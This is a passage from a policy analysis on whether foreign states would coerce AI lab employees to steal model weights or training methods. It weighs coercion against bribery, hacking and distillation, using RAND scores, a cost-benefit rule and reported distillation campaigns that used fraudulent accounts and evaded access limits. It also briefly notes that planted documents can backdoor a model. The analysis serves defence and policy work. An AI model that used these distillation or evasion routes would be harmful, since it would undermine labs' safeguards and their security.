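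The survey also weakens the sceptic's argument about reporting, which depends on frightened employees trusting the authorities. About half of the Chinese respondents were afraid that those authorities were watching them, and the fear was more common among foreign citizens (55.9 per cent) than among US citizens (40.0 per cent). Yang describes FBI agents visiting academics at the University of Cincinnati and asking them to inform on Chinese colleagues, with an implied threat of more scrutiny if they refused. Such stories give Mara another reason to keep quiet. Tokuda warned the committee that suspicion based on ancestry undermines the trust and cooperation that counterintelligence needs. If so, such suspicion makes coercion more likely to succeed.

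Secrets could also reach China without coercion if suspicion drives employees away. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that countermeasures against espionage can backfire if they drive scientists out of conscientious projects. An engineer who returns to Beijing because she feels unwelcome in San Francisco takes years of know-how with her, much of which she may lawfully use in her next job.

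## The view that coercion is one human route among several

RAND treats insiders as one of the most serious risks, but it doesn't rank an employee who gives in to a threat above one who takes a bribe or says too much at a party. It set out to identify which routes a lab must close to keep its secrets from a particular kind of attacker, whereas calling coercion a leading or minor route is a claim about its share of the danger.

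### The 2024 catalogue

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 routes an attacker could take to a model's weights, in nine categories. Most of the routes are technical, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords or compromising a supplier. Five are human: bribery and other willing cooperation, extortion, getting the attacker's own candidate hired, gaining financial or legal leverage over the company, and getting its leaders to approve access.

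The researchers generally included a route only if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully. For extortion, they cite an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families, and reports that China intimidates and coerces exiles on an unparalleled scale. Neither example comes from a technology company, but the Ukrainian case is the closer parallel to a lab because the officers held secrets and Russia allegedly used the threats to get them. A government that intimidates exiles may only want to silence them.

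RAND then scored how feasible each route would be for five levels of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table shows five of the routes. Social engineering means tricking staff into letting an attacker in, for instance with a fake email.

| Attacker | Rough upper limit of one operation | Extortion | Bribes and cooperation | Candidate placement | Social engineering | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
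| Amateur | 1 person, several days, $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Opportunistic professional | 1 person, several weeks, $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | 10 people, several months, $1 million | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Leading state, standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Top state, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

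Extortion and bribery have the same score in every row, so the table doesn't support the view that one is much more feasible than the other. A crime syndicate and a state's standard operation also score the same, although only the state can imprison an employee's father. If the experts had been thinking mainly of pressure on relatives abroad, they would probably have scored the state higher. They may have been thinking of leverage that criminals also have, or the five-point scale may be too coarse to show the difference.

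The low scores for amateurs are a little odd, since RAND itself remarks that even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them. But a criminal with a few days to spare may not know which employee to threaten or what to ask for.

### What a score means

A score is a rough judgement of how likely it is that a single operation could carry out the attack. It is not a percentage, and RAND makes several assumptions that affect how to read it.

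The scores are for an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. A frontier lab should be better defended, so the scores may be too high for some routes. The extortion score may be less inflated, because good passwords and up-to-date software don't protect an employee's family.

An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if the attacker never reaches them. If a foreign service threatened Mara and she gave it a login that brought it one step closer to the guarded servers, that would count as successful extortion even if the service got no further. A 4 for extortion is therefore a weaker claim than "a state could probably steal a model by threatening someone".

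The score also includes how willing the attacker would be to go ahead if the attack were necessary to steal the weights. It doesn't predict how often a state would choose extortion over something easier. A service might be willing to threaten Mara if it had no other way in, but never do it because it could read her lab's messages instead.

RAND may also understate the danger by looking at one operation at a time. It estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. Even a method that usually fails would sometimes succeed at that rate, although those operations would be spread over many targets besides AI labs.

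The scores also do little to separate the routes open to the strongest attackers. For a top state pursuing a top priority, at least half of the 38 routes score 5, including extortion, bribery and candidate placement. For a state's standard operation, at least nine routes score higher than extortion, and most of these involve software flaws, stolen credentials or compromised suppliers. This fits the sceptic's claim that states have easier ways in, but the difference is only one point on a rough scale.

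RAND mainly used the scores to decide which defences a lab needs against which attackers, and for that purpose it treated anything above 1 as feasible. Its advice would have been the same if extortion had scored 3 or 5 instead of 4. RAND did not design the table to measure how much theft comes from threats, so quoting the 4 as such a measure misreads it.

### Leverage the attacker creates

Harris and Harris describe leverage that exists before the state approaches anyone, such as parents in China or a flat in Shanghai. RAND adds leverage that attackers create themselves, as the consultancy contact did by using Mara's first leaked document against her.

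On this view, every employee with useful access is a potential victim, whatever their origin. Mara's colleague Daniel grew up in Ohio and has no family or property abroad. Neither a check on where his family lives nor suspicion based on ancestry would single him out. But if he sends one internal document to a friendly consultant, the consultant can use that to threaten him.

A lab can weaken created leverage in a way that it can't weaken family pressure. Daniel is afraid of what his employer or the police will do to him, so his lab can reduce that fear by promising to treat early confessions leniently. If he believes the promise, he can go to the security team after the first document, and the consultant can no longer use that fear to control him. Mara's lab can't make a similar promise about her father.

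RAND describes tactics that vary widely in severity. At the mild end, an attacker might have a local criminal offer an employee $1,000 to do something. This starts as a bribe, but leaves the employee with something to hide. At the extreme end, a state might systematically arrest, kidnap or torture members of a family. RAND notes that a tactic's severity affects its difficulty and the risk to the attacker. That gives a state a reason to start with a small bribe, even when it could threaten a relative.

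### Why a threat is often unnecessary

According to RAND, an attacker can lie to an employee about who it is and what it wants, though people with no experience of human intelligence tend to imagine a spy who must openly bribe or threaten the employee into betraying the company. By lying, the attacker can avoid two problems with an open approach. Many employees would refuse out of loyalty, and a report to the authorities would implicate the spy's government.

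The attacker can also tailor the lie to the target. If an employee thinks the lab should be more open, the attacker can pose as a transparency campaigner. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear about a plan to slow it down. Someone with no strong views might accept a fee for trying out a new product. Some of these people may believe they are doing good.

On this view, human operations in general are more plausible, but coercion is less necessary. If a state can get the secret with a false name and a sympathetic story, threatening the employee only adds the risk that they will go to the FBI.

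Deception also hides the government behind an operation better than pressure on relatives does. When an officer visits Mara's parents and mentions her father's pension, she can guess which government sent him, because hardly anyone else could stop the pension. The service therefore gives up much of the anonymity that, in RAND's view, makes human operations safer than people assume. By contrast, a consultant who blackmails Daniel over a leaked document can keep his false identity throughout.

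But deception doesn't work for everything. An employee can explain a training trick without realising how valuable it is, but copying a huge, guarded file is hard to mistake for a harmless favour. Someone with strong convictions might still copy the file for a cause, but the service would have to find such a person with the right access. A deceived employee may also eventually work out what is going on. The service then has to give up on them or threaten them, so some deceptions will turn into coercion.

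### The 2026 study and careless talk

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the catalogue to algorithmic insights, keeping the nine categories and listing 44 routes. Six of the routes are new, including surveillance from outside a building, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, which the friendly stranger used on Mara at the conference dinner.

Another new route is through former employees, who may not recognise which of the things they know are secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this route can also involve extortion. A state that wants Mara's knowledge could wait until she has left the lab, when the security team no longer sees her every day and she may not know whom to call.

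Workshop participants consistently named human intelligence as the category that deserved the highest priority. This supports Harris and Harris less strongly than it first appears to, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain the concern mainly in terms of employees who give information away by accident in casual conversations, conference presentations and social settings. A researcher might describe a new method too freely over dinner without anyone threatening her, and perhaps without a spy present. A lab could suffer many leaks of this kind without any of its employees being coerced.

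Participants in the study also thought human threats were highly feasible for attackers at every level, even amateurs. In 2024, however, extortion, bribery and candidate placement all scored 1 for amateurs. The newer study covers a wider range of human routes, which may explain the difference, since an amateur can overhear a conversation far more easily than run a blackmail operation.

Readers can't check this explanation because the 2026 scores are missing. The text refers readers to Appendix D for full results, but that appendix covers only compartmentalisation (dividing secrets among teams so that few people know them all). The 2024 table is therefore still the only place RAND has published separate scores for extortion and bribery, and it covers weights rather than insights.

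One passage in the appendix does bear on coercion. It describes a hypothetical lab with the strictest possible security, whose most sensitive teams work in separate buildings with no network between them. Even a very capable state would then have to break into each building, or else recruit or coerce someone on each team. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which coercion's share of the risk grew as the lab closed its other weak points. Few labs are likely to be near that stage, since such measures would restrict researchers' travel and might even require them to live on site.

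### How far to trust the experts

Both studies rest on expert judgement, and few of the experts specialised in the human side of spying. RAND interviewed 32 people in 2024, of whom 14 were senior staff at frontier labs and only two were specialists in insider threats. Lab staff know their own systems well, but they may never hear about a colleague being threatened.

RAND's researchers drafted scores and revised them in response to experts' comments, partly through workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The published figures represent a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a strict average. This method made sensible use of the experts' time, but a score may have gone unchanged because few experts knew enough to challenge it.

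The experts also disagreed most about the areas that cover state coercion. Their views on human intelligence varied widely, and they agreed less about what the two strongest levels of attacker could do than about the weaker ones. RAND doesn't publish the range of opinions behind each score, so the 4 for extortion by a state could reflect broad agreement or a compromise between people who thought it easy and people who thought it rare.

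Twenty people took part in the 2026 study's workshop, half of them remotely, and three had expertise in human intelligence attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked them to rate each route as feasible or not, then combined the answers into a five-point score. This score reflects how many people thought a route was feasible, not how feasible they thought it was. A route that everyone thought would only just work could score higher than one that half the group considered almost certain to work and the other half considered impossible.

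Professional background influenced some of the answers. Participants from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether costly physical defences such as soundproof rooms were worthwhile, but most participants from intelligence considered them essential against states. The two groups may also disagree about coercion, since intelligence officers have seen human operations that never reached the news. Many national security experts told RAND in 2024 that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states. They may be right, but outsiders can't examine that experience, just as they can't examine the anonymous interviews in the Gladstone report.

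Despite these problems, both groups of experts agreed that insiders are a major risk, and their agreement doesn't depend on any single score. That conclusion is enough to justify many of the defences. For example, restricting a secret to a few people reduces the risk from bribed, threatened and careless employees.

Other defences depend on which of the three the lab is dealing with. Training can help someone who talks too freely, but Mara needs a security team she trusts enough to tell about the officer's visit. The measures against insiders listed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include software that flags unusual behaviour, but it would probably flag her only once she had started collecting files.

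## Whether a state would choose coercion over hacking, paying or copying

An intelligence service that could stop Mara's father's pension would still have to decide whether that was the best way to get her lab's training method. It might instead hack the lab's internal messages, if they are badly protected, or pay a colleague who is short of money. It could also try to copy the model using its answers, which the lab sells to the public and resellers pass on to people in countries the lab tries to exclude.

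### A rule for comparing routes

A state could compare its options by working out what each one is worth:

W = pV − C − qD

Here p is the chance that the route succeeds, V is the value of what the state gains, C is the cost, q is the chance that someone exposes the operation, and D is the damage to the state if they do. A state following this rule would ignore any route worth less than zero and try the most valuable one first. It could also use several at once, though each extra route would add less.

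Rearranging the rule shows that a route makes sense only if the prize is worth at least (C + qD) / p. Officials have rivals and deadlines and probably don't calculate this neatly, but the rule still helps show what would have to change before coercion became attractive.

The table gives a rough judgement of how four routes compare for a state such as China.

| | Coercion | Recruitment | Hacking | Distillation |
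|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low if the state already has leverage | Pay, plus the search for someone willing | Moderate, and higher against a well-defended lab | Low per answer, but it takes millions of answers |
| Chance of success | Depends on one frightened person | Good with a willing person, but few are willing | Depends on the lab's security | High until the lab's safeguards improve |
| What the state gets | Whatever the person can reach, perhaps with gaps | The same, with fuller explanations | Files and messages, or a way towards the weights | Some of the model's abilities, without its weights |
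| Risk of exposure | High if victims report threats | Moderate | Moderate | Very high, because the lab sees the traffic |
| Damage if exposed | Probably high | Moderate | Low so far | Low so far |
| Repeatability | Poor, since one report alerts the lab | Fair | Good | Very good |

The rule covers only one attempt, but a state trying to keep up with a fast-moving lab needs new secrets every few months, so it matters whether a method can be used repeatedly.

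An example with invented numbers shows how the ranking can change. Suppose the lab's full secret is worth 200 points to the state at first, and a distilled copy of its model is worth 100. Later, the technology is four times as valuable and the lab has made hacking and distillation much harder, but coercion and recruitment are as difficult and risky as before.

| Route | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
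| Distillation | 0.9 × 100 − 10 − 0.9 × 5 = 75.5 | 0.1 × 400 − 40 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.5 |
| Hacking | 0.3 × 200 − 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 | 0.05 × 800 − 40 − 0.5 × 20 = −10 |
| Recruitment | 0.1 × 200 − 15 − 0.3 × 60 = −13 | 0.1 × 800 − 15 − 0.3 × 60 = 47 |
| Coercion | 0.2 × 200 − 5 − 0.4 × 150 = −25 | 0.2 × 800 − 5 − 0.4 × 150 = 95 |

Coercion goes from the worst option to the best only because the lab's defences improved and the prize grew. If just the defences had improved, all four routes would be worth less than zero, and the state would do better to leave the lab alone. If just the prize had grown, coercion would be worth 95 points, but hacking would be worth 220 and distillation 345.5. A large state might then use all of them, with threats playing a minor part.

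The example also depends on the assumption that bribery works only half as often as threats. With these numbers, bribery would be the better option if its chance of success were above 16 per cent, because exposed bribery would do the state less harm than exposed threats. Better network security doesn't stop people from taking bribes, so bribery remains an alternative to coercion even when the state can't get the secret by technical means. Coercion therefore makes most sense when the few people who have the secret can't be bribed.

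### Copying through the front door

Distillation is the route with the most public evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using it to copy abilities from its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around OpenAI's access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

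Distillation is also easy to repeat and redirect. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Coercion is harder to redirect, because an officer who had spent months pressuring Mara's parents could not quickly switch to a different lab's secrets.

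In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly warned that the distillation campaigns had been running since late 2024. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies described operators who switched to another route automatically when a provider blocked one. They put the total at billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and said Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. That month Anthropic also tied more than 23 million Claude exchanges to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). This is almost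 seven times Moonshot's February figure, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

These accusations come from interested parties. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China, and it used its findings to argue for them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the agencies' warning as an attack on China's AI development. But three American companies and three government agencies have described much the same pattern, and some of the details are very specific. Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign adds to a model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that companies relying on distillation should have little confidence in the models they produce, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

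Exposure has so far had few consequences for these companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, even though a panel of government agencies had approved the additions. It did so to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October Washington had still not blacklisted anyone over distillation. Part of the reason may be that it isn't clear any existing law forbids distillation. Toner points out that major AI companies routinely distil their own models and that academics do it for research. Threatening a pensioner has no comparable legitimate use.

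Washington's restraint could mean that a state caught coercing employees would also go largely unpunished. In the invented example, cutting the damage from 150 points to 20 would make coercion worth 27 points from the start. It would still rank third, but a state with officers to spare might try it.

The companies that distill models also wouldn't be the ones deciding whether to coerce an employee. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing ordered them. A company can buy thousands of fake accounts to improve its next product, but it can't stop a pension or detain anyone's father. If distillation became impossible, the companies would have to persuade an intelligence service to threaten Mara for them, and the service might have other priorities.

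Copying models through distillation is getting harder. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which limits one way of extracting the model's reasoning, according to Zhou. By late November Z.AI had missed its target date for launching a new flagship model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. New American restrictions, which took effect on 19 November, also limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. A source told reporters that these restrictions could push the launch into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

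Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead, a person familiar with the company told Reuters. The decision rule predicts this, since anyone blocked from one route should move to the next-best one, and exploiting another lab's less protected model is much easier than coercing an engineer. An intelligence service might have started threatening people at the same time without any reporter hearing of it. But if labs differ in how well they protect their models, everyone will still be able to distill the least protected ones easily.

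### Hacking people and networks

On 1 October 2026 the security company Proofpoint disclosed a Chinese hacking campaign against AI experts. The hackers emailed the experts while posing as well-known figures, including Lynne Parker, a former White House science official. They typically proposed a joint AI project and then directed the recipient to a website that stole passwords (*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, 2026). They also posed as an Anthropic employee (DiMolfetta, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, 2026).

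This campaign is weaker evidence about theft from labs than the headlines suggest. It targeted fewer than ten people, whom Proofpoint described as experts on regulation, export controls and national strategy. Proofpoint thought the choice of targets suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". An email account at a think tank is unlikely to contain a lab's training method.

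The campaign does show how little hackers lose when an attempt fails. Alex Engler, a former White House official, received a message from the false Parker, thought it seemed slightly off, and checked with others in the field. The hackers lost one invented project and could write to someone else the next day. But if an officer threatens Mara's parents and she goes to the FBI, the service can't undo the visit or blame it on an unknown person using a fake email address.

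Some states may also hand this work to contractors. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026) describes a China-linked group that probably does nothing except break into email accounts. It suggests the group may be working under a specific government contract, while other groups carry out surveillance and harassment. If so, different organisations may handle the hacking and the intimidation of exiles, and a state would not have to choose between them.

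Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that one Chinese attacker had linked about twenty AI models together to attack real victims (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). The tools were old and unsophisticated, but AI let the attacker try many approaches. Defenders can also use AI to find basic lapses such as default passwords and unencrypted data, which Lohn says lie behind most major intrusions. He didn't think it was clear yet which side would benefit more, so it would be rash to assume that hacking will become much easier or much harder.

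Two of Lohn's other observations bear on coercion. Companies are writing down more of what their staff know, including experience that used to exist only in engineers' heads, so that AI systems can use it. If Mara's lab does this, a hacker who copies the files has less need of Mara. But individuals are also starting to keep searchable records of their conversations with AI systems, including things they might not tell a spouse, and Lohn warns that thieves could use these records for coercion. A service with no leverage over Mara's colleague Daniel, who has no family abroad, might find some by hacking his laptop.

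### How much China wants the weights

All of this assumes that the state badly wants the secret, which Lohn questions in China's case. He argues that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems whatever the cost, whereas China is trying to reach as many users as possible. Chinese developers give away models that are cheap to make and good enough for many purposes, so they can undercut American companies without needing to match the best American models.

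Lohn supports this with Beijing's restrictions. China's internet firewall blocks American AI services, and American companies also refuse to offer them there. When he testified in April 2026, China had not bought any of the American AI chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy, although smugglers were bringing in chips worth billions of dollars. He also thinks Beijing worries about foreign models that carry their designers' political views or hidden triggers. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 planted documents can put such a trigger into a model.

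A government with these fears might be reluctant to run an American model in a sensitive system even if it had stolen the weights. It could study the model or train other models on its answers, but both are less useful than running it. A training method raises fewer suspicions, since Chinese engineers could apply it to their own model. If Lohn is right, a Chinese intelligence service that decided to threaten someone might be more interested in what the person knows than in the weights they could copy.

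But Lohn thinks China's reasons for stealing AI were limited until recently and are now growing. His main example is Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws that Anthropic had not released to the public. He thought China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. The labs also hold lists of thousands of unfixed security flaws, which would be useful to any country's hackers. Overall, Lohn calls China's incentives "mixed".

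Nobody can distil a model they can't query, so a lab that keeps its most powerful system private rules out the easiest way to obtain it. The lab also signals that the system is unusually valuable. In the invented example, these two changes made coercion the best option. Hacking and bribery would still be possible, though.

A state may also be able to wait for a lab to release a model and then copy it. By September 2026 the American agencies were accusing Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which CyberScoop described as Anthropic's most advanced model on general sale. If a lab releases something similar to its private model within a few months, coercion gains the state only those months. They might matter a great deal to a military planning an operation, but not much to a company that wants a cheap chatbot. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, so the state would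 be taking a serious risk to gain fairly little time.

### The means to threaten

China, at least, can coerce people through laws that demand cooperation, control over travel and power over relatives at home. In March 2026, Chinese officials summoned two Singapore-based co-founders of Manus, an AI company Meta had bought for $2 billion, to a meeting in Beijing. The officials questioned the two men about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Operation Fox Hunt, China's campaign to bring back people it is pursuing abroad, is an older example. Lohn lists it among the coercive measures China has used to get AI researchers to return, but doesn't name any researcher it targeted.

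In both examples, China wanted the people themselves, and neither involves a government forcing someone to steal from a foreign employer. An intelligence service that wants secrets from Mara's lab needs her to stay in San Francisco and keep her job. Still, the Manus case shows that living abroad offers little protection to someone who travels back. If Mara has kept her citizenship and flies home when her father falls ill, officials could stop her from leaving.

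Newer rules would make that easier. Under China's 2026 entry and exit regulations, the grounds for banning a citizen from leaving include illegal acts overseas that endanger national security or interests, according to DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation*. "Interests" is broad, and an official could mention the possibility of a ban to Mara's parents without ever imposing one.

China has also restricted foreign travel by AI staff at domestic companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, apparently to protect its own trade secrets (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the requirement to hand in passports an informal exit ban, imposed without court review. Officials this worried about what their own engineers might reveal abroad presumably see the value of what engineers at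 American labs know.

The same restrictions suggest that coercion could hurt China's own efforts to recruit scientists. Beijing has spent years trying to attract Chinese scientists home with money and prestige. If researchers abroad learned that officials had threatened a colleague's parents, some would decide never to return, and others might move their families out of China. The damage in the decision rule should therefore include lost recruits as well as American sanctions. It is hard to say how much this would deter a security ministry, because a different part of the government is responsible for attracting scientists.

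### Willing and unwilling helpers

An intelligence service that wants useful secrets needs more than an employee's agreement, because explaining a training method properly takes judgement. A willing helper can point out that the published version omits an important step, notice when a newer method has replaced it, and answer follow-up questions. Under coercion, Mara can follow every instruction exactly without volunteering anything.

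Coercion should work best for a single delivery that the intelligence service can easily verify, such as a stolen password or a set of model weights. The service can try the password, and its engineers can test the weights by running the model. Coercion should work worst for a steady supply of research advice, which is much harder to check. A training run based on that advice could fail because the employee lied, because the employee misunderstood the question, or because the engineers made a mistake.

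A helper paid for each secret has a reason to exaggerate its importance or to sell old work as new. Mara is more likely to hand over too little. She might also ask more intelligent questions about what the service already knows, and later report to the FBI.

Threats can also lose their force. Her father may die, or her parents may move abroad. If the service carries out its threat and stops the pension, it loses some of its leverage, and she may decide that the worst has already happened. She also has no guarantee that the service will leave her family alone after she complies, and if she expects it to keep raising its demands, she has a reason to refuse the first one.

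For these reasons an experienced service would probably mix threats with rewards. It might restore the pension, pay her generously and promise that her parents will see the best doctors. The money helps keep her cooperative and makes it harder for her to go to the police. Coercion and recruitment are therefore less distinct than they appear in the example, and a service may start with whichever gets it the first document.

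### Russia, Iran and the Gulf states

Russia has less to lose than China from another scandal, because Western governments have already imposed heavy sanctions on it. It has also been accused of coercing Ukrainian intelligence officers. Both points make coercion by Russia more likely than coercion by China. But Russia has far less computing power than China for training large models, so a training method would be less useful to it. Finished weights would be more useful, since running a model takes much less hardware than training one.

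Russia and Iran can also get capable AI without stealing anything from an American lab. Chinese developers release model weights that anyone can download and run. These models are free and about half a year behind the best ones, so a government that threatened an engineer would gain only that half-year. Mahmood cites an April 2026 newspaper report that Chinese firms were marketing intelligence on American forces in the Iran war. If such firms will sell to Iran, it may not need to run the models itself.

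Public information suggests that Iran relies heavily on deception when it approaches foreign experts. Hackers aligned with Iran routinely pose as journalists or scholars, and sometimes invent several people in the same conversation, according to Paul Hastings' *Chinese cyber actors impersonate House committee chair*. But they target people who work on foreign policy, and the method would probably be less effective against a lab's guarded servers. An Iranian engineer with parents in Tehran could be as vulnerable to coercion as Mara. Iran, like Russia, has relatively little left to lose in its relations with Washington, so the main deterrent may be that it could do little with a lab's research.

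The Gulf states have more to lose. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are building large data centres with American chips, and both have invested in American AI companies. Their governments can put pressure on employees' relatives at home, but they can buy much of what they want, and an investor may learn a lot about a company without breaking any law. If a lab found that one of them had threatened an employee, the United States could cut off the chips on which its AI plans depend. For a Gulf government, D in the decision rule is therefore very large and V is fairly small. V could rise if the labs stopped selling their best systems abroad, because the Gulf states could no longer buy what they wanted.

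## How many researchers a foreign state could pressure

Nobody has published a count of the employees at any frontier lab whom a foreign state could pressure. The figures people quote describe where AI researchers studied, where they were born or which visas they hold. Harris and Harris had only one lab researcher's estimate, that "well over 50%" of frontier lab researchers were foreign-born. Better data exist on how many people in American AI come from China, but using them to estimate how many people a state could threaten takes several more steps, each involving some guesswork.

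### What the Talent Tracker counts

The most widely used figures come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute's think tank, MacroPolo, introduced in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). MacroPolo sampled researchers whose papers had been accepted by NeurIPS, a large and selective AI conference. It treated them as roughly the top 20 per cent of the field and called them "top-tier". It recorded each researcher's country of first degree, place of graduate study and current employer.

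In this data, the country of a researcher's first degree is a proxy for origin, so a Chinese-origin researcher is anyone who took a first degree at a university in China, whatever their current citizenship.

The 2019 sample had 675 authors. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise with the 2022 conference. MacroPolo has since closed, but The Economist applied its method to 600 randomly chosen papers from the December 2025 conference, which had almost 4,000 authors. The table shows where top-tier researchers at US institutions took their first degrees. The 2022 shares are those in ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?*

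| First degree from | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 37% | about 35% |
| China | 27% | 38% | about 35% |
| Anywhere else | 42% | 25% | about 30% |

India and Europe each supplied 11 per cent in 2019.

Between 2019 and 2022, the Chinese-origin share of top-tier researchers at US institutions rose from 27 to 38 per cent, mainly because researchers there from other foreign countries fell from about a quarter of the world's top tier to about a tenth. The rise probably didn't come from a wave of arrivals from China. US institutions' share of the world's top tier fell from 59 to 42 per cent over the same period, so their Chinese-origin researchers made up about 16 per cent of the world total in both years. By 2025, US institutions had 32 per cent of the top tier, and the share made up of their Chinese-origin researchers had fallen to about 11 per cent of the world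 total. The number of these researchers may still have grown, because NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025.

Most of the 2019 researchers have stayed in the United States. Matt Sheehan, who helped build the tracker, and Sophie Zhuang looked up the 100 people in the original sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked or studied at US institutions. Their Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), found that 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, but the result is close to the historical stay rate of roughly 90 per cent for Chinese PhD students.

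### Conference authors and lab staff

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of the 41 worked at seven large technology firms, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla, which few people would call frontier labs. So probably well under 41 of the original hundred had a job with access to a frontier lab's secrets.

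The tracker also counts graduate students at US institutions, and it classifies organisations by where they are headquartered. A researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would therefore count as working at a US institution, even though Chinese officials could easily summon that person. The sample leaves out anyone whose employer doesn't let them publish. The Economist points out that America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive labs, so the people who know the most valuable secrets may be the least likely to appear in the sample.

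Data on lab employees are scarce. Company-level figures are not public, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), which instead cites a CSET estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. That estimate would include an American who studied at Oxford. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, writes that the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading labs "runs up to 70 percent". This figure is the top of a range rather than the share at a typical lab, and it covers every country of birth.

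The most useful evidence on a single lab comes from The Economist, which examined 483 people whom OpenAI credited with contributing to GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. This is less than half the 35 per cent found among NeurIPS authors, even though the NeurIPS figure counts only first degrees. One reason may be that OpenAI's list includes marketing, design and leadership staff. If those staff made up a third of the list and none had Chinese degrees, the share among everyone else would be about 22 per cent. They would have to make up well over half the list for that share to reach 35 per cent.

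*In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that when Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's superintelligence team in June 2025, he named 11 researchers, all of them immigrants and seven of them born in China. The Economist mentions a leaked list of the lab's staff that described half as being from China. Both are small groups of unusually sought-after researchers, so they are a poor guide to the rest of Meta. But they suggest that people from China may be more common among a lab's most valuable researchers, whom an intelligence service would most want to reach, than among its staff as a whole.

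Government visa records don't measure how many researchers a foreign state could pressure. Meta received about 6,300 approvals in 2025 for H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, but that figure includes engineers across a company that mostly runs social networks. Anthropic had 219 approved between the fiscal years 2021 and 2026 (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). Both figures include every nationality and leave out permanent residents, naturalised citizens and people on other visas, such as the O-1 for those with extraordinary ability. Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that the US government might take immigration action against its staff, but the filing gives no count of those affected, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (EconoTimes, 2026).

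Official figures by citizenship exist for students. Non-citizens receive nearly half of the AI-relevant PhDs awarded in the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). This figure describes people at graduation, and many will change citizenship, country or field before a lab hires them.

Together, these sources suggest that 15 to 40 per cent of a frontier lab's technical staff are of Chinese origin. Sheehan's estimate in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, falls within that range.

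### Why origin is a poor measure of exposure

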